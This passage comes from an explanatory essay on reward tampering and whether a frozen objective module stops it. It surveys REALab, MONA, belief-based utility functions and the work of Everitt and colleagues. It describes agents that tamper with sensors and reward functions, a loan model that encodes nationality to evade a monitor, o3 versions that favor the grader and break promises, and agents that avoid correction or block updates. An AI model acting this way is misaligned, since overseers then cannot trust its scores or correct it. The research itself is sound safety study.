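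This is good evidence that a fixed reward rule doesn't prevent tampering when the agent writes the rule's input. It is much weaker evidence about whether models would look for a way to write that input, because Africa and Ting gave the models one and rewarded them for using it. It also doesn't refute Turner. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's essay covers, which makes well-rewarded outputs more common. High grades earned high rewards, so the models gave more of them, without needing any concept of reward. For someone relying on a frozen objective, the score becomes equally useless whether or not the models have such a concept.

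### Asking about one action while taking another

An earlier experiment gave agents a tampering opportunity that they had to find for themselves. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent's feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so an agent that pushes a block changes the number it receives. (Strictly speaking, this changes the score after the reward function has computed it, whereas covering a camera changes the input. A frozen reward function can't prevent either.)

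The agent's task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 point from apples. An agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks averaged 14.8.

Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled approval. A supervisor rates how good an action would be in the long run, and the agent tries to maximize this rating one step at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

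Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. The supervisor rates work at 5 and pressing the button at 0. An ordinary agent that asks about the action it takes will get 5 for working and 100 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent decouples the two and presses the button half the time. Whichever action it asks about, the button adds 50 points on average:

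| Action the agent asks about | True rating | Average rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 55 |
| Press the button | 0 | 50 |

Work still comes out 5 points ahead, so the agent learns to work.

The general proof follows the same idea. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ its true rating, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and training changes them in proportion to the rating received times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$, its average contribution to the change is

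$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0.$$

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once.

The apple task gave these results:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
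| Approval, first training method | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, first training method | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, second training method | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, second training method | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably came from bumping into them by accident. Decoupled approval matched this rate with one training method and came close with the other. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it will still throw one if it comes across one while gathering apples.

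Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it stopped 98% of the episodes of a tampering agent it had not been trained on. But the penalty failed because the detector was itself an evaluator, with errors an agent could exploit. An agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. By the end, it was tampering undetected in 46% of episodes.

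The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. The household robot could violate this by persuading a supervisor that persuasion is good, which would raise the rating of that action in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. Decoupled approval also requires the supervisor to understand the long-term effects of actions that the agent never takes. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the ratings, and most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise.

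### A blocked camera and a coded loan application

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a related method. Its agents also maximize only the immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful an action will be in the future.

In one test of MONA, an agent in a gridworld earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. But there are two boxes, and the agent can use one to block the camera's view, then push both into the hole. This raises the agent's total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while an agent trained with MONA delivered only one box.

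Farquhar and colleagues calculated these policies by value iteration, as in Turner's cocaine example. Their result therefore shows that the incentive to tamper exists and that short-sighted training removes it, but not that a neural network would learn to tamper. Africa and Ting recall a more natural example from 2017, in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

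Another MONA test bears indirectly on decoupled approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and cast doubt on identical finances when the applicant was English. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this.

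The researchers then changed where the approval came from. Instead of asking whether a rewritten application looked good, they had a frozen model make the loan decision from it and used the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The hidden code came back, because the frozen model was a fixed target and the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone steered its decisions.

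They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on how it turns out. This rules out strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see, including very good ones. It also fails to prevent single actions that fool the overseer, so a robot would still earn approval by telling its supervisor a convincing lie.

### Do language models aim at what the grader rewards?

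These experiments don't show why an agent tampers. To find out, researchers need cases in which the model believes that the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created such cases by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. None of the documents described a model acting on this information. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, and each used the style its documents attributed to the grader, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced them.

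Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

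| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The promise test doesn't quite show that a model is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because a model that breaks its promise also completes its task. The coding styles are better evidence, because single and double quotation marks do the same job in Python, so a model that switches between them to suit the grader gains nothing else. At most, this suggests that training can produce the kind of motivation that would make tampering attractive, since writing code that a grader likes isn't itself tampering.

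The method worked reasonably well on three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. It mostly identified the right one, although the user-pleasing model often appeared to favor the grader. It also detected a large change in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

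Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and that implanting beliefs might change a model in other ways. They also describe more direct signs in newer systems. For example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

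These findings weaken the prediction that training will not make systems pursue reward itself, at least for language models that already know what a grader is. They don't establish how often such models would tamper if nobody had arranged the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar view of experiments in which language models altered their own graders. It describes the rates as low and the training as artificial, and says the main uncertainty is how models would behave under natural conditions.

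### Gull chicks, sweeteners and thirsty rats

Animals provide evidence from outside AI training runs. Evolution gave them largely inborn evaluators, such as a liking for sweet tastes, which get their inputs through senses that can be fooled.

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's beak to get food. In the 1940s, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that a thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. In 2009, Carel ten Cate and colleagues re-examined Tinbergen's related experiments on the color of the spot on the beak. Tinbergen had corrected some of the counts because chicks had seen one model more often than the others, but later popular accounts left out the correction. A repeat of the experiment with a better design supported the corrected conclusion that chicks prefer a red spot.

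The rod is an adversarial input in the sense used for image classifiers, since it draws a stronger response from the chick than the thing that response evolved to detect. But Tinbergen made the rod, so the chicks weren't tampering with their own inputs. Artificial sweeteners are closer to tampering, because people make them for themselves to get the taste of sugar without its calories.

Artificial sweeteners activate the body's taste sensors but not the sugar sensors in the gut, which signal the brain through the vagus nerve. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues showed in 2020 that mice offered sugar water and artificially sweetened water drink both at first, but drink almost only the sugar water within about two days. Even mice that can't taste sweetness learn to prefer sugar. The gut sensors, which are harder to fool, thus correct a preference that taste alone would get wrong. In this respect, the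 mouse resembles a robot whose objective module combines readings from separate channels. This protection is limited, because electrodes in a rat's brain can bypass both kinds of sensor.

The comparison with a frozen module fails in an important respect because an animal's drives change with the state of its body, so the same food can be attractive before a meal and unpleasant after it. A frozen module could imitate this if it also received a reading of hunger, as LeCun's robot does from its battery gauge. Experience also affects what an animal pursues. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses thirsty rats that didn't act as if sugar water was especially satisfying until they had drunk it while thirsty. They resemble the person who has never tried heroin, and their behavior suggests that an agent might ignore a tampering opportunity until it had used it once.

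However, rats don't always need the experience. In the salt experiment, they had learned to avoid a lever that signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When researchers made them salt-deficient for the first time, the rats approached the lever at once, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

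## Does it help to judge the agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings?

A robot that tapes a photograph over its camera changes the image that its joy classifier receives, but its world model still includes the tape, because that helps the robot predict what the camera will show next. If the objective module scored the world as the robot models it, instead of the image, the photograph would not raise the robot's score.

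In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed judging an agent's beliefs instead of its sensor readings, as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard gives the example of dogs that are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy without looking. Watching a film doesn't change his beliefs about the real world, even though it changes what he sees.

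Let $h$ be the agent's history of actions and observations, $q$ the model it has learned, and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. The utility is then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

an average over everything that might be going on, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next setting, and it can overwrite its own observations with any values. If it watches the switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It therefore leaves its observations alone, because always overwriting them would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5.

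That agent earns utility for knowing something, so it obviously benefits from looking. But the idea also works when the agent's task is to change the world. Suppose the module's score is the probability that the people in the house are happy. If the robot updates its beliefs consistently and takes its own tampering into account, then for any observation $o$ it might arrange to receive,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{happy} \mid o)\big] = P(\text{happy}).$$

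Good news would raise the probability and bad news would lower it, but the two balance on average, so the robot can't expect to raise its score by choosing what to look at. To expect a higher score, it has to do something for the people.

This holds only if the score is proportional to the probability. Suppose instead that the module gives a score of 1 whenever the robot is at least 90% sure that everyone is happy, and 0 otherwise. A robot that is 95% sure scores 1 if it doesn't check, but expects only 0.95 if checking would settle the question, so it has a reason not to check. A robot that is 80% sure has a reason to check, because it can score 1 only by checking.

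### Fake diamonds that don't count

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent could fill its view with fake diamonds and earn 320 points in 100 steps, compared with 98 for honest work. If the module instead counts the diamonds that the agent *believes* are in the goal area, honest work still earns 98 but tampering earns 0, because the agent knows that it has taped four pictures to its lens and that the goal area is empty.

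This requires a model that keeps track of the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues explain why ordinary training could produce one. The agent has a clear view at the start and can clear it again later by adding a fifth picture. A model trained to predict future images will therefore predict better if it remembers where the real diamond is while the pictures hide it. If the tape could never come off and nothing the agent saw later depended on the diamond, remembering its location would not improve the predictions.

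### Rewards computed from the whole history

A module could also ignore the agent's beliefs and read the complete record of its actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues state in their Claim 7 that some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy can reliably perform the task. Because the record contains every action, the function can check whether the agent has followed that policy so far, and give reward only while it has. On the diamond board, it would reward an agent that moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops, but would stop giving reward if the agent stepped on the tampering tile.

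Anyone who could write this function could more easily program the moves directly. Designers want a function that recognizes success however the agent achieves it, so it has to determine from the record which observations to trust. On the board, the function could subtract one diamond for every picture on the lens. A household robot has far more ways to interfere with its camera, and its builder would have to anticipate them all or train a network, in effect a second world model, to infer from months of video what really happened.

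Beliefs are a convenient summary of the history. They can't contain more information than the history does, so a history-based function can capture any task that a belief-based one can, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The history also has the advantage over beliefs that its format never changes, so an old video contains the same pixels however much the agent has learned since.

### Which part of the model should the module read?

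The designers of Hibbard's agent have to define its utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function applies to. They therefore write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a match in its model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps exploring. The match can also change as the model develops.

The model has to be accurate too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and gets shot while trying to dry their hair.

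Even an accurate model doesn't settle the matter, because a good model of the world includes the camera. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* divides the state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, which covers the world, and a delusion $d$, which converts the true reward into the observed one. If utility depends only on $\check s$, then $d$ drops out of the calculation and the agent gains nothing by changing it. But the following is also a function of the state:

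$$u(s) = d\big(u'(\check s)\big),$$

where $u'$ generates the true reward. This utility reaches its maximum when $d$ always outputs the maximum reward. An agent with this objective would tamper in full knowledge of what it was doing.

The joy classifier could easily end up with such an objective. The camera was working in all the footage that the raters scored, so "the people are happy" and "the camera shows happy people" explain their ratings equally well. A network trained on latent states might learn either. The builder could add footage from a covered camera, scored by raters who can see the room, but would have to do something similar for other kinds of tampering. Small mistakes would do limited harm, because if a delusion can never change the utility of a state by more than $\epsilon$, it changes the agent's expected utility by at most $\epsilon$.

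### The same belief in a different code

Suppose the builder gets all this right and freezes the module. The world model keeps learning, and its way of storing beliefs may change. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. Let the first mean that the household is happy and the second that it is unhappy. One model stores 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the frozen module scores a belief by reading the first number, it gives these results:

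| The agent's belief | Old model stores | Score | New model stores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that people are happy | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure that people are unhappy | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

The agent would now try to make the household unhappy. Neither the household nor the module has changed, and the new model may predict events better than the old one.

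A perfect swap is artificial, but prediction training often gives a model no reason to prefer one code over another. Many latent world models learn by minimizing the squared distance between the predicted next latent state $\hat z$ and the actual one $z$. Suppose the encoder rotates every latent state by a matrix $Q$ and the predictor changes to match. Then

$$\lVert Q\hat z - Qz \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2,$$

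so the prediction error is exactly the same. A frozen classifier that reads particular coordinates would nevertheless give different scores. Other terms in the training objective may rule out some of these changes, but they would have to rule out every change that matters to the classifier.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) shows how badly a frozen network can perform when the world model that supplies its inputs keeps training. Nijjer used a small agent based on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains a policy on events simulated inside it. After the agent learned one simple grid game, Nijjer froze the policy and trained the world model on a second game, without replaying experience from the first. In three runs, the policy's scores on the first game fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07, compared with about 0.96 for a trained agent. The frozen network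 was a policy, not an objective module, but it depended on the world model's latent states in the same way an objective module would.

### Would the agent stop its own model from learning?

An agent that foresees such a change might try to prevent it. Suppose the household robot expects to earn 0.7 per step with its present model. An update would improve its plans enough to earn 0.9, but with probability $p$ it would also reverse the code. The robot would then pursue the wrong goal and earn only 0.1 as its present model and module judge the results. A robot that takes this into account accepts the update only if

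$$0.9(1-p) + 0.1p > 0.7,$$

or if $p$ is less than 25%.

Everitt and colleagues state the general result in their Claim 8: when its reward function is fixed, an agent that plans around future changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The claim assumes the model is private, which means it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent could also keep its goal by changing the reward function to match the new model, but an immutable module is meant to prevent that. Freezing the objective can therefore give an agent a reason to stop learning.

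Claim 9 is about an agent that plans as though its current model will choose all its later actions. This agent has no incentive to influence the model, so it lets its developers retrain it. It would also accept an update that reversed its goal.

For this second agent, Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering if the module interprets the beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent could earn reward by getting into belief states that the module misreads. They argue that accurate interpretation is possible in principle, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable if the agent doesn't tamper with its model. But they also acknowledge that further training can change how a model represents the world, and Claim 9 doesn't protect against that.

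### Changing latent states in LeCun's design

LeCun's design faces this problem because its immutable cost module scores latent states from an encoder that keeps learning. Steve Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe motivations, criticized the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that latent states would be much harder to rate than video frames, because they also reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score may depend on which of the two the agent is attending to. He also asked how an immutable module could work if the latent variables it reads keep changing.

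One commenter answered that immutability is a matter of degree. To them, an "immutable" module is one that people revise very slowly and carefully. Developers could also slow the world model's learning so that everything that uses it can keep up, though the commenter suggested that the model's higher levels might then have to stay nearly fixed for five years at a time. This is consistent, but LeCun wants an agent that learns about the world by acting in it, and the proposal gives up much of that.

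LeCun's recent work goes in the opposite direction. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, lets a world model learn while the agent acts. Before each new plan, the system compares the latest latent state with its prediction and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. By default, the adjustment changes the final layers of both the visual encoder and the predictor, so the encoding of the latent states can shift a little each time the agent replans.

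In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the adjustments raised one planner's success rate from 53.3% to 66.0%, or to 78.7% when the system updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. Wang and colleagues conclude that world models should keep training after deployment.

AdaJEPA is unlikely to reverse its goal, but for reasons that wouldn't protect a joy classifier. Its objective is to minimize the distance between a predicted state and an encoded picture of the goal. If the same updated encoder processes both, rotating the latent space doesn't change that distance. But nobody can supply a single picture of human welfare to use as the goal. AdaJEPA also makes only a few small updates, at most 30 in an episode, before it starts again from the original model, while a household robot that learned for years would never be reset this way.

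Wang and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the original latent states into pictures. It still produced recognizable pictures after the updates, which suggests that a frozen module could tolerate changes this small. But it sometimes drew a red block as gray, the color in its training data, or an unfamiliar shape as a familiar one. A frozen objective might similarly score a new situation as if it were a familiar one.

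### Freezing the encoder too

The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder along with the module, so that the same image always produces the same latent state and the same score. *FARM* (2026) similarly keeps a robotic world model frozen and uses a network with only 33,985 parameters to detect failures from the model's internal states. In a new setting, developers can use this network unchanged or retrain it on labeled successes and failures from that setting. The world model stays frozen in both cases.

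Freezing everything can stop an agent from learning at all. When Nijjer froze the world model, the agent never learned the second game, because it practiced only in imagination and the model could imagine only the first. (Nijjer ran this test once and stopped it early.)

Developers could instead freeze the encoder and keep training the predictor. The predictor would still learn to output states in the frozen encoder's code, so the module could still read them. In AdaJEPA's tests, updating only the predictor worked about as well as the other options when the shape of a block changed, but less well when colors, lighting or maze layouts changed, because some of the error was in the encoding. A frozen encoder would also limit what the household robot's module could distinguish. If the encoder gives a polite smile and a happy one the same latent state, further training of other parts of the system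 will not separate them.

### Refitting the module after each update

Another option is to let the code change and refit the module each time. In a longer experiment, Nijjer's agents learned four games in a row while keeping all their past experience, and a network that predicts reward trained alongside the world model throughout. The policy always forgot one of the games. On that game, the network's ability to distinguish success from other moments ended at 99%, 106% and 101% of its earlier level in three runs, even though the latent space had drifted. Nijjer concludes that parts trained with the world model follow the drift, whereas frozen parts decay.

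The robot's builder could do the same by keeping the video and the raters' scores. After each update, the builder would run the old frames through the new encoder and fit a new classifier to the old scores. This would freeze the ratings and the fitting procedure instead of the weights.

This is probably the most practical choice for a classifier, but it gives up the guarantee that freezing provided. Each new classifier may agree with its predecessor on every rated frame but make new errors on others. The builder would have to test for these errors after every update, which is hard if the robot updates its encoder every few seconds.

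### Translating between representations

The last option keeps the old objective and translates the new representation into the terms the objective is defined in. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this for agents that replace their whole ontology, the set of states or objects they use to model the world. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it will have to work out what its goal now means.

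Let $U$ be a utility function on the old states and $\phi$ a map that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The translated utility of a new state is the average of $U$ under that distribution. To find $\phi$, de Blanc searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. The best map from ten searches matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere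 else, as one would hope.

The goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached an end. If its goal had been to stand in the old second position, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The structure of the two models can't determine whether the designers would have wanted to give the middle position half credit. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies.

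For a neural network, developers could run the same video through the old and new encoders and train a translator to convert the new latent states into the old ones. The objective module could then stay unchanged. But the translator would lose any distinction that the old encoder couldn't represent, and it could make large errors on scenes unlike those in the video. It would also become part of the observation function, so developers would have to protect it from tampering and retrain it whenever the encoder changed.

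## Can the agent rewrite, bypass or replace a frozen module?

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be safe from outside changes as well as from training. Calling the module "immutable" can mean only that training never updates it or, more strongly, that nothing the agent does can alter it. The first doesn't guarantee the second. For example, the household robot's joy classifier is a file on a computer. Training skips the file, but any program with permission to write to the disk can still change it, and a capable robot might learn to run such a program.

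The rest of the agent acts on a number that should be the module's output, $R(o;\theta_R)$. Without any help from training, the robot could break this arrangement in several ways:

- It could edit the stored weights, for example by installing a classifier that gives every input the highest score.
- It could overwrite the output, changing the number on its way from the classifier to the planner. The REALab agents did something similar when they pushed the blocks that carried their feedback.
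- It could ignore the module by rewriting its planner to use some other score.
- It could build a successor that has no joy classifier, such as a new program or a second robot, and leave the work to it.

Only editing the weights changes $\theta_R$. In the other cases, an engineer comparing the classifier's file with the original copy would find no difference.

An agent might not need ordinary access to files. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent might be able to use the bug to set its own score, even though it can only press the game's buttons.

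The builder might have the module penalize tampering, but the penalty can work only if the agent takes it into account beforehand, when it decides whether to tamper. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the original reward function can't penalize the agent once a new one has replaced it.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Some animals have had the chance to bypass their own evaluators. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward.

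In the experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), each time a rat stepped on a pedal, an electrode in its brain delivered a current for up to half a second. Without any current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The early presses occurred because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening. With the electrode in a rewarding spot, rats pressed the pedal at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour in the most rewarding region.

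To reach the next pedal that delivered stimulation, the rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet. They endured far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would endure for food. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces an account of a hungry rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms. The rat received stimulation halfway along one arm, where it always stopped and never reached the food.

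Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but direct stimulation can avoid this limit. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) trained mice to press a lever that activated dopamine neurons with a laser, and the mice didn't slow down as they would have with food. The effect depends on which part of the brain is stimulated, though. Olds's rats slowed down considerably over a full day if the electrode was in the forebrain, but not if it was in the hypothalamus. Everitt and colleagues write that such rats forgot to eat and sleep, which is a little too strong, because one of Olds's rats did sleep after pressing the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours.

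The electrode directly produced activity in the rat's brain that had the effect of a reward, regardless of what the rat saw, tasted or digested, without having to change how the brain evaluates food. The comparison with a robot is loose, because the experimenters implanted the electrode and the rat only had to find the pedal. But once a rat had felt the first stimulation, it searched eagerly for more, which fits Turner's view that inexperience protects an agent only until it first comes across the opportunity.

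### When changing the function pays

Whether an AI agent would want to tamper with its objective module depends on how it judges its plans. Everitt and colleagues study this on a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board where the agent can change the coefficients in its reward function:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

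Each coefficient is +1 or −1, and the agent flips the sign by stepping on a special tile. The agent again starts with the faulty function, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The user corrects it if the agent visits.

This board has one diamond and two rocks. The table shows how many points per step the agent would earn under three scoring functions once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Function in force at the time | Starting function | Intended function |
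|---|---|---|---|
| Make both coefficients +1 and gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, whichever function produces it. It therefore flips the diamond coefficient to +1 and gathers everything, for 3 points per step. An action can affect the reward either by moving objects, as the designers intended, or by changing the coefficients. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. One exception is a function that already gives every state the maximum reward, because the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

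### Judging plans by the present objective

According to Everitt and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the program, which starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The program rewrites its code only when the searcher finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone.

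If the program leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later, so it won't accept a small improvement if it would do better to keep searching. It also has to pass up every improvement it can't prove useful, and there may be many of these. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real computer would run out of time on many proofs that do exist.

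The proof has to use the utility function that the program has now. A new function that always returned the maximum would therefore not count as an improvement just because it gave higher scores. Everitt and colleagues generalize this idea to agents that don't prove anything. At time $k$, a standard agent and an agent of the new kind maximize the expected values of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

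where $m$ is the last step of the episode. The only difference is that $\Theta_k$, the present function, replaces $\Theta_t$, the function in force when the reward arrives. By the starting function in the table, gathering everything is worth 1 point per step and gathering only the rocks is worth 2. The agent therefore has no reason to flip the diamond coefficient.

LeCun's planner comes close to this design because it scores predicted states with its current cost module, so a plan to install a joy classifier that gives higher scores would gain nothing from those scores. But the critic could restore the incentive to tamper, because it learns to predict the costs recorded in the agent's memory. If the robot ever overwrote the module's output, its memory would contain very low costs from then on, and the critic would learn to predict low costs for states that lead to overwriting.

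### Agents that guard their objective and agents that don't care

Two agents that judge plans by their present function can still differ in what they expect to do if the function changes. Everitt and colleagues' two types of agent differed in this way, and one avoided the user while the other accepted the correction.

The type of agent that avoids the user expects that a correction would make it gather the diamond, which scores −1 per step under its current reward function. According to Claim 2, the only instrumental goal this type may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

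The type of agent that accepts correction expects to gather rocks whether or not it meets the user. According to Claim 3, this agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function.

The claims depend on assumptions about the reward function:

1. It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
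2. It contains no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful.
3. It scores the state of the world and not the function in force at the time. A function that gave points for having a particular reward function would be a reason to install that one.

Claim 2 needs all three assumptions, and Claim 3 needs only the first and third. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions. The household robot would probably violate the first, since its manufacturer might inspect the joy classifier and use what it finds to decide what to do with the robot.

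In Claim 2, "preserve" means that the agent tries to make its later actions score well under its present function. It doesn't need to keep the same file to do this, and might replace the classifier with a faster one that leads to the same behavior. So even an agent that reliably guards its objective may violate immutability in the stronger sense.

The agent that accepts correction has the opposite weakness. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves, under similar assumptions, that such an agent may or may not modify itself at any step, because the modification doesn't affect the value it calculates for a plan. If deleting the classifier's file freed disk space, even a tiny benefit from that space could lead the agent to delete the file.

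Whether an agent guards its objective may depend on its learning algorithm. SARSA learns the value of an action from what the agent goes on to do, including anything it does under a changed objective. Q-learning instead uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally produce agents that guard their objective, while Q-learning may produce agents that don't.

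An agent that accepts changes to its own objective might still build a successor that resists them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore defines a stricter property, recursive corrigibility. A goal is recursively corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to resist updates and any agents it encourages the agent to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition assumes for now that we know which actions create agents without this property. For the household robot, someone would have to decide which actions those are. Writing a script that turns on the dishwasher is clearly harmless, but writing one that plans the whole week's chores may not be.

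### Guarding the module while faking its input

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can still tamper with its sensors. On the board where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, the present function counts the pictures as diamonds, so the agent would leave the function alone and fill its view with fake diamonds.

Ring and Orseau note that being a Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. In Schmidhuber's standard example, the utility function is the expected sum of the rewards the machine receives as input. The machine could correctly prove that faking this input would increase the sum.

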